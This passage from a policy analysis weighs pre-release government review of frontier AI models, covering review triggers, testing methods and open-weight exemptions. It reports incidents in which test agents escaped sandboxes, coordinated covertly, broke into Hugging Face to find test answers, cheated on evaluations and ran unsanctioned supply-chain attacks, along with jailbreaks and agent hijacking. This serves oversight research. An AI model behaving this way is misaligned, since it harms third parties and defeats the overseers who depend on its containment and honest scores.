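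Those figures show that unclear rules can keep models out of a market, and that the problem can ease as the rules become clearer. They are weaker evidence about the effects of mandatory pre-release review, because neither the EU nor the UK requires approval before launch. The study measures how often companies chose to delay a launch or skip the market. It does not estimate the value of what users missed or of any harm the rules prevented. The causes it suggests are tentative, as the researchers say, and the report has not gone through formal peer review.

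A second way to judge the delay is to compare it with how long a developer stays ahead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for language models, for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index, OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A 30-day review would last about 60% as long as that median lead.

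A 30-day delay would be a serious loss for a developer whose rivals don't have to wait. But if every leading developer faces the same delay, all the launches move back and their order stays roughly the same. The seven weeks may also understate how long a company stays in front, because a developer can replace its own leading model, as OpenAI appears to have done in April 2026 when GPT-5.5 Pro outscored GPT-5.4 Pro.

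Short leads also mean that users lose little when one model arrives a month late, if a rival will offer something just as good within weeks. The Decoder adds that recent changes of leader have brought smaller jumps in capability than in GPT-4's time. The daily benefit in the worked example should therefore be low for a model slightly ahead of its rivals, but it could be high for one that can do something new. Such a model is also the most likely to carry new risks.

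### Losing ground to China

David Sacks gave the administration's side of the Fable 5 dispute in mid-June, but by the end of the month he was warning against restrictions on access. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes his post on X, in which he recalled that President Trump had declared a global AI race a year earlier and chosen to win it by favouring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", he wrote. RANE, a risk analysis firm, also warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

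Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. More recent scores fit this pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 on the index in May 2026, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. Delaying every American launch by 30 days would shrink the average gap between publicly released models by about a seventh, or a four-month gap by a quarter.

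The gap would shrink once, rather than with each new model, as long as developers could keep training and using their models internally during the review. Sacks's argument is stronger if reviews slow development itself, for example because developers need revenue or experience with real users before they can build the next model. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that the pressure on laboratories to keep overtaking each other has helped drive AI's rapid progress. A long or unpredictable review could weaken that pressure.

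Axios also reports that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity in two evaluations. If that is right, an American review for cyber risk would prevent less harm than its supporters hope, because attackers could use the Chinese models instead. The argument doesn't apply to a model that is well ahead of anything available in China, and officials said in June that Mythos was in a class of its own.

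### Permission to publish

*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) made the free-market case against pre-launch reviews in May 2026, after reports that the White House was considering them. Turner Loesel, who works at the James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warns of a "permission-slip" system in which the government stands between a developer and its revenue and can therefore demand concessions. He suggests that the first condition might be protection against cyberweapons, but that a later administration might require a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

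China is his main example, and its filing procedure did grow into something close to a licence. But the Chinese government already controlled what its citizens could publish. A democratic legislature could limit reviewers to a few named dangers and let developers appeal to a court. Both measures would make abuse harder, though a later legislature could remove them.

Loesel prefers voluntary testing. He cites a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which laboratories would share models with materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release, so the government could identify threats and coordinate a response. This would cost little and require no new law, but the developers most likely to decline may be those whose models most need review.

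The events of June also complicate Loesel's argument, because officials had the leverage he fears even without a formal gate. It is therefore fair to compare a gate with this kind of improvised intervention. A gate with published rules might delay models that officials would have left alone, but it might also replace some of the improvised delays.

### Who should decide

Both developers affected in June objected mainly to how the government had acted. OpenAI said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", as RANE reports, but described complying as the best way to obtain wider access later. Anthropic had gone further and asked for a statutory power to block models. A company that expects some government control has good reason to prefer a law, because it would know in advance what it must show and would have grounds to appeal.

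Investors also complain about uncertainty. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the interventions "hugely bearish" because laboratories may be worth less if the government controls when they can launch. A fall in share values is a loss to developers, but it counts in the public test only if it reduces useful investment.

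Binding rules tend to favour established developers, who may support them partly out of self-interest. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that laboratories might game the benchmarks that regulation depends on. A fixed, public test lets honest developers know what to expect, but it is also easier to cheat.

Some supporters of review want the state to make the decision because they don't think the industry can. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, even a sincere developer launches too early, because other people bear most of the harm and the developer underrates it. Competition probably makes this worse, since a developer that waits alone loses customers to its competitors. Gottheimer's bill and the SAFE AI Act would both give the decision to the government.

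The usual reply is that officials have biases too. The public may blame a regulator for a disaster it failed to stop but rarely notices the benefits of a model it held back, which gives the regulator a reason to be too cautious. A president who wants to win a race with China may push the regulator to be less cautious. CAISI's small budget also limits its expertise. If it caught a tenth of serious flaws instead of half, the break-even harm in the worked example would rise from $33 billion to about $165 billion. Giving the state the final decision is much easier to justify if the state also pays for people who can make that decision well.

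## Choosing which models are reviewed, and when

The worked example showed that review is easier to justify when it covers a few risky models instead of every launch. A good trigger therefore selects only the risky models. The main candidate triggers are training compute, measured capability, the developer's revenue, a material update and a credible report of a flaw.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a simple design, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The developer knows the figure first, usually months before launch. A company that rents out the chips can roughly estimate it from how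 many it supplied and for how long.

Compute is easy to measure, but De Mooy calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". For example, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding. A compute threshold between the two would have required a review of GPT-4.5 but not of the stronger GPT-5.

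OpenAI managed this by changing how it used its compute. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of data and then improve it in post-training, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. Until recently, most of them used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more compute effectively in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

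A compute trigger also covers models that turn out to be unremarkable. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

GPT-5 is not an isolated case. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. GPT-4 is usually estimated to have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, which puts most of those models below 6 × 10^25. That is under California's threshold, though many of them would have exceeded the EU's. Epoch AI expected compute to start growing again with GPT-6, because post-training could not keep expanding at the same rate for much more than a year. A threshold as high as California's may therefore cover more of the newest models than it did in 2025.

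A developer can deliberately stay under a compute threshold by moving work into post-training, or by using a large internal model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI points out that it is unclear whether the large model's compute should then count towards the smaller model's total. A law that uses a compute threshold has to specify whether it counts, or developers will choose the interpretation that suits them.

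### Measured capability

A capability trigger depends on what the model can do, such as the share of hacking tasks it completes in a fixed test. The classified American threshold is of this kind. Capability is much closer than compute to what a reviewer cares about, and a good capability trigger would have selected GPT-5 for review.

The developer's own testers learn the score first, and a developer that wants to avoid review can keep the score low by testing half-heartedly. It might give the model few attempts and no tools, or leave on safeguards that make it refuse tasks. A contributor to *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an online forum discussion, complains that companies sometimes have specialised internal versions that they don't seem to test at all. A misleadingly high score can also trigger an unnecessary review, because a model may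 have seen the answers in training or found a way to cheat.

The larger difficulty is that someone has to test a model to find out whether it triggers a review, and a thorough test is most of the work of a review. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that good tests of hacking skill are becoming prohibitively expensive because they use more and more compute.

A two-stage procedure avoids much of this problem. Every developer runs a public screen that takes little effort, and only the models it flags get a closer test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggested in April 2025 that better automated evaluations and training metrics could identify worrying models before anyone does more demanding work. De Mooy would combine a public screen, based on compute or capability, with classified attack tests, so developers could predict whether they face a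 review without learning how to pass it.

Suppose developers produce 200 new models and updates in a year, and ten of them are dangerous enough to need a full review. If the screen catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags a fifth of the other 190, it sends 47 models to the closer test and spares reviewers from testing the other 153. The closer test can correct the 38 false alarms, but nobody rechecks the one dangerous model that the screen missed. The screen should therefore err toward flagging too many models.

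Training compute works reasonably well as one part of a screen for choosing which models to review, because a regulator can ask for the figure before training ends. The GPT-5 case is a reason to add a short capability test for models below the compute threshold.

### Developer revenue

Revenue is the easiest trigger to check, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. California uses it to decide which developers of large models have the heavier duties, which makes sense because a large company can afford the paperwork.

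Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory funded by billions of dollars from investors can build a very capable model while it has no product and almost no revenue, whereas a rich company's minor model poses little risk. A start-up that publishes a dangerous open-weight model may never earn enough to qualify for review. A developer could also avoid review by putting its model in a separate company with few sales, unless the law counts the revenue of the whole corporate group.

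### Updates

Developers keep changing a model after it has passed a review. They release new checkpoints, which are versions of the weights saved at different points in training. They also connect the model to tools such as a web browser, change its instructions, or loosen a filter that annoys customers. Any of these changes can alter the risk, even though the product keeps its name. China's registry can miss such changes because it tracks families of models and rarely individual versions.

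Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are an example of the opposite mismatch, because they differ only in their safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure during a hacking test can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A reviewer who checks only whether the weights have changed would miss a change of that size.

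The developer is the first to know about an update, and often the only one. If the law covers only "material" updates, a developer can call a change minor or split it into several small ones, but if it covers every update, reviewers will spend most of their time on trivial fixes. Customers also make changes by building software around the model that lets it plan and act over many steps. According to the forum discussion on testing, the most capable version of a model usually doesn't exist yet when the model is released.

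The FDA faced a similar problem with medical devices that use AI, and addressed it with predetermined change control plans. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a plan with its device application. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a significant change outside the plan still needs one.

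For a frontier model, the plan might let the developer make answers faster, add languages or retrain the model on newer data. Before each change, the developer would rerun an agreed set of hacking, biology and jailbreak tests and send the results to the reviewer. The plan would also set limits, such as a hacking score no more than five points above the score of the version the reviewer cleared. Removing a classifier, giving the model a powerful new tool or opening it to a new group of users would require a fresh review.

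The limit has to apply to the total change since the cleared version. If the developer compares each update only with the one before, ten updates of two points each would raise the score by 20 points without exceeding a five-point limit.

The analogy with a device that looks for tumours is imperfect because a general-purpose model can gain a dangerous skill from training meant for something else. The device has one stated use, so its maker can list the changes that matter and say how to test them. For a general-purpose model, the plan would need broad tests after every substantial retraining, which would remove part of the saving.

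### Reports of a flaw

The last trigger is a credible report that a model does something dangerous or that its safeguards fail. A researcher, customer, rival or attacker may be the first to find the flaw. A reviewer assesses credibility by reproducing the finding and judging how much harm it makes possible. Since most reports arrive after launch, this trigger works better for reopening a review than for starting one.

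A rule that triggered a review after any jailbreak, regardless of severity, would cover almost every model. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards on each within 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The GAO accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, but its success against all four suggests that such a rule would keep every major model under permanent review. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with other companies to address this problem.

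A developer can weaken the trigger by limiting what outside researchers may test or by keeping reports private. The trigger also depends on who receives the report. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Amazon took its concerns about Fable 5 to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already close to the Mythos rollout because large banks planned to use the model. An outside researcher without Amazon's contacts would have had trouble reaching anyone with the power to act. The August framework did little to change that. Sources told Axios that it has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents their models cause before release.

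### The attack on Hugging Face

A review at launch cannot prevent harm that a model does before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was still testing the agents.

Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 and did not intend to release. OpenAI was running it through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability. It relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, for containment. Agents inside the sandboxes could install software through an internal service called Artifactory.

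The first signs had appeared two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent had a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to get access through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and replied, and by 26 May the agents had a working message board and a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around that time.

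On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call responders advised against stopping the run. A week later the agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the vulnerabilities it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet the next day. On 10 July one found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Over the following three days, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for answers to the test. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

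Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

These details come mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people read them. As an outside check, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI over six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's account is also unflattering, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from it that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

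A review required only before launch would never have covered Internal Model 1, because it was not being launched. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, is a harder case for supporters of launch review, because the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release on 8 July. Within days, agents running Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The clearance may still have been right, since the public product had protections that the test lacked. But reviewing the product revealed little about what the same model might do inside the laboratory.

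More testing would not necessarily have helped either, because the agents escaped during a test. A pre-release review that requires developers to test dangerous abilities with safeguards off creates more chances for this kind of accident, so it also needs rules for containing the tests.

OpenAI has since adopted its own capability trigger for internal work. If a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, automated monitors must read its written reasoning during all training and evaluation that involves tools. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Someone also has to act on the warning, as the June alert showed. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

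ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will also open internal models and systems to four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of post-training. OpenAI announced this in the same week that California sued it over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". After documenting 44 incidents in which agents from major developers misbehaved, METR also called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

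### Quarterly assessment

Helen Toner, who heads the Georgetown research centre CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, wants to stop using public release as the main safety checkpoint. She told Axios in June, before the Hugging Face attack, that companies have such strong reasons to launch fast that any test or approval required before release could easily be rushed. She added that staff could misuse an unreleased model and that it could leak to adversaries. She proposes assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, "say, quarterly".

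Testers told Axios in July that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Reviewing models on a fixed calendar would ease the pressure to rush, because no launch would have to wait for the result. It would also cover models like Internal Model 1.

Assessing each of the six companies that signed the White House accord every quarter would mean 24 assessments a year. If CAISI spent its entire $10 million annual budget on them, it would have a little over $400,000 for each, which is probably not enough for a serious assessment of everything a company has in its laboratory.

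Assessors who visit every three months could also miss warning signs and even whole models. The first sign of trouble at OpenAI came on 8 May, 64 days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Assessors visiting every 91 days from a random starting date would have had about a 70% chance of visiting during those 64 days, and about a 50% chance of visiting during the part of that period after the agents had reached the internet. They would still have had to notice the problem. New models could also be released and replaced between visits. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, said the time between model generations is "measured in weeks" (Associated Press, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*). The rules could require a company to call the assessors in early when a model passes the public screen or sets off a serious alert.

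A supporter of launch review can answer that release changes the danger. Before launch, the users are mostly staff and selected partners whom the developer can identify. Afterwards, anyone can look for a way past the safeguards, and one person who finds it can share it with every other attacker. Anthropic and its testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, yet Amazon reported a jailbreak two days after the launch. However severe it was, the testers had either missed it or not thought it worth delaying the launch for. An assessment two months before launch may also examine safeguards that the developer replaces before release.

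Both arguments are sound, and they concern different risks. Regular assessments suit a model's capabilities and the developer's internal controls, while the safeguards need a check close to launch. If the regular assessment has already covered the slow part of the review, the launch check can be short, which removes most of the disadvantage of waiting.

### Open-weight models

Review before release matters most for open-weight models because developers can't recall them, but the August framework reportedly excludes them. According to Axios, the text also states that nothing in it restricts open models "once they've been released", which leaves the period just before release unaddressed. Officials told companies at the August briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to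 Open Models* (2026).

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Models small enough for a personal computer take longer to catch up, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* still expects any new frontier capability to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. (The seven-month average lag for Chinese models cited earlier goes back to 2023 and covers only one country's developers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

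Supporters of the exemption can use the lag to argue that open models add little risk, since people have already had closed models of the same strength for months. That is only partly true, because users of the closed models faced filters, monitoring and the possible loss of their accounts, none of which restrains someone running a downloaded copy.

Competition with China is a stronger reason. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, which carries an AFP report, gives it as the likely motive. Chinese laboratories will not volunteer their models to the US government, so a wider framework would burden only the open developers who cooperate. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models. Washington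 has instead considered making American hosts of Chinese models liable for breaches, and cutting off access to the models without a licence.

Market power is also a consideration. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source laboratories worry that review will favour closed models by making them the "government-approved" ones. Exempt developers may therefore not see their exemption as a benefit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seems to fear an oligopoly of closed developers more than Chinese competition.

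Critics answer that the exemption undermines the review of closed models, because holding one back gains at most the four months or so that an unchecked open model needs to catch up. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser under President Biden, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objects in the AFP report that a voluntary scheme for closed models only "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

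A policy can require review of open models and still encourage their release. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the free-market Manhattan Institute, calls for more American open-weight releases because Chinese ones have become the global default. It proposes that laboratories commit to releasing capable open versions on a regular schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. In return, the laboratories would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.

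A gate could also apply one capability threshold to open and closed models, and exempt any open model no more dangerous than those people can already download. Most small developers would then never face a review. The few whose models were more dangerous than that would have to wait before uploading them, a step they could not reverse. Foreign developers could still publish without a review, so the American wait would achieve less the closer foreign models are to American ones.

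### Three models under each trigger

The table applies the triggers to Claude Fable 5, Internal Model 1 and Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It uses California's figures for compute and revenue. The capability threshold is set at the level of Mythos 5, which an official described in June as the administration's concern.

| Trigger | Claude Fable 5 | Internal Model 1 | Kimi K3 |
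|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 operations | Anthropic can check; outsiders have to estimate | OpenAI can check; it has said publicly that the model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | Outsiders can estimate it from the weights if they know how much training data Moonshot used |
| Measured capability | Yes, because it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 | Probably, but its agents escaped during the kind of test that would settle it | Needs a test, and the US framework exempts open models |
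| Developer revenue above $500 million | Yes | Yes, although the model earns nothing | Depends on Moonshot's sales, which reveal little about the model's danger |
| Material update | Yes, when it returned on 1 July with a new classifier | Only if the rule covers checkpoints during training | Moonshot could report its own updates, but anyone can alter a downloaded copy |
| Credible report of a flaw | Yes, on 11 June, two days after launch | Staff saw signs in late May; Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July | A report could lead to a warning, but no one could recall the copies |

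## Testing for harm before release

Once a model is under review, the reviewer needs evidence of the harm it could do. Testers generally start by testing what the model can do with its safeguards off, because a model that is harmless in that state needs little further checking. They then try to bypass the safeguards, observe how the model behaves when it works unsupervised and, if there is time, measure whether it helps real people do something dangerous.

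### Capability with the safeguards off

For a capability test, the developer has to supply a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and has no classifiers blocking its answers. The tester also needs a realistic task. In cybersecurity, the task is often to break into a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network.

UK AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

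In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished 6 of 10 attempts. The difference from the April score is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because two equally good checkpoints would show a gap at least that large in the same direction about 18% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, an industrial-systems range that no model had solved before, so the improvement was probably real, and a reviewer who relied on the April test would have underestimated the newer checkpoint.

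A success shows that the model can carry out such an attack under the conditions of the test. The Last Ones had no active defenders, setting off alarms had no consequences for the model, and the model started with access to the network. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but it couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

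Failures are harder to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so its failure was little evidence of how well it can handle industrial equipment. A model may also fail only because the tester set too small a token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit, and UK AISI expects that it would have gone further with a larger budget.

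UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted way in. On 1 December UK AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed attempts, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

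Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It had automatic protection on individual machines, but no security team to respond to alarms. UK AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. An error in the router's set-up let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

These results came almost three months after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, too late to inform the decision to launch it. OpenAI had already rated the model Critical on other evidence. In one test, OpenAI found that Astra could build a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a malicious file. One such success is enough to show that a model has a dangerous skill.

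A low average score can hide such a skill. The security company Irregular tested the same model on hacking challenges graded by difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those at the top level. While attempting them, Astra still found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software.

### How scoring changes the result

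Running a test made of many small tasks takes less time than building a new range, but the results depend heavily on how the tester scores them. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

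METR (2026) scored the results in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each way of handling cheating has a flaw. A model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, so counting every cheat as a failure can understate its ability. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with long, difficult work it didn't do. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval in that row is so wide.

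METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. For this it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but the outside evaluator reached it partly from the developer's own numbers.

METR's difficulty is not unusual, since UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a law required extra review for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. A rule that relies on a test score therefore has to specify how to treat cheating before anyone runs the test.

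Token limits raise the same problem. UK AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task in its narrower hacking tests so that it can compare models over time. Without that limit, recent models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, the estimates for long tasks depend on just six tasks of eight hours or more.

### Whether the safeguards hold

OpenAI says severe cyber harm could come from malicious people using the model or from the model acting without authorisation. Tests of the safeguards address the first risk. Testers need the finished product, with the same filters and monitoring as the public release.

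A common measure is how long skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. The institute's testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

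A jailbreak shows that a model's safeguards can fail, but testers still have to find out what the jailbreak unlocks. That question was the central dispute about Fable 5. If testers find no jailbreak, the result applies only to those testers, their methods and the hours they spent. Better methods can make an old result obsolete. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a model that resisted human testers for several hours in 2025 might not resist that technique for as long.

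Testers can also find a flaw and wrongly dismiss it. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the team then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker feeds an agent instructions that make it act against its user. The combined attack worked about half the time, and under certain circumstances it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access.

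Early access to the product helped the CAISI team understand how it was built, and the team later attacked the released version. Attackers keep looking for weaknesses after a launch, so testing the safeguards is most useful if testers can also continue.

### Behaviour without supervision

The next tests check what a model does when nobody has asked it to attack anything. Testers need a version that can use tools such as a command line. They also benefit from seeing its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts.

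UK AISI developed such a test after an accident. In July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models when agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

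The new test avoided that danger by simulating everything. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed the model partway through a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and people that Astra tried to contact. The team generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with up to 200 turns per run. They switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to see how it would behave without them.

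The researchers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that the real target relies on. Astra sometimes created a fake identity, offered harmless improvements to an open-source project to gain its maintainer's trust, and then submitted malicious code. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never completed one. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to open a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

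The team designed the scenarios to draw out this behaviour, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's classifiers would also probably have blocked much of it. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute rate, since Astra and Sol faced the same kind of situation.

The researchers added one line to the instructions in the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Developers and customers can therefore reduce the danger by writing clearer instructions. But the four remaining attacks are more worrying than most of the 26, because they happened despite clear instructions.

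Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs in those ten scenarios. Each time, the same automated reply told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A reviewer who counted only these requests would have thought Astra the most careful of the three.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way round. In Astra's system card, the report published at a model's launch, OpenAI called Astra better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in everyday coding but worse when it is stuck on a hacking task that it can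 finish only by doing something forbidden. A pre-release review needs both kinds of test, because frequent small failures and rare serious ones can each do a lot of harm.

The system card also described UK AISI's early results, which came from a less realistic version of the simulation. The security company Socket noted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left these findings out. Anyone who read only the announcement would have had a more favourable picture of the model than the outside testers did.

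*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) uses records of the July accident to describe a way to find out why a model took a bad action, which a count of such actions does not explain. The investigators summarized the model's work up to just before a key event, changed one piece of information in the summary, and let the model continue with simulated tools. If the model attacks with the original summary but not with the altered one, that information probably influenced its decision. This helps a reviewer distinguish a model that misunderstood its instructions from one that ignored them, and the two problems need different repairs.

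### Whether people do more harm with the model

The tests above measure the model, but making a biological weapon also requires handling equipment and materials. The most direct way to measure uplift is therefore to test people on that physical work.

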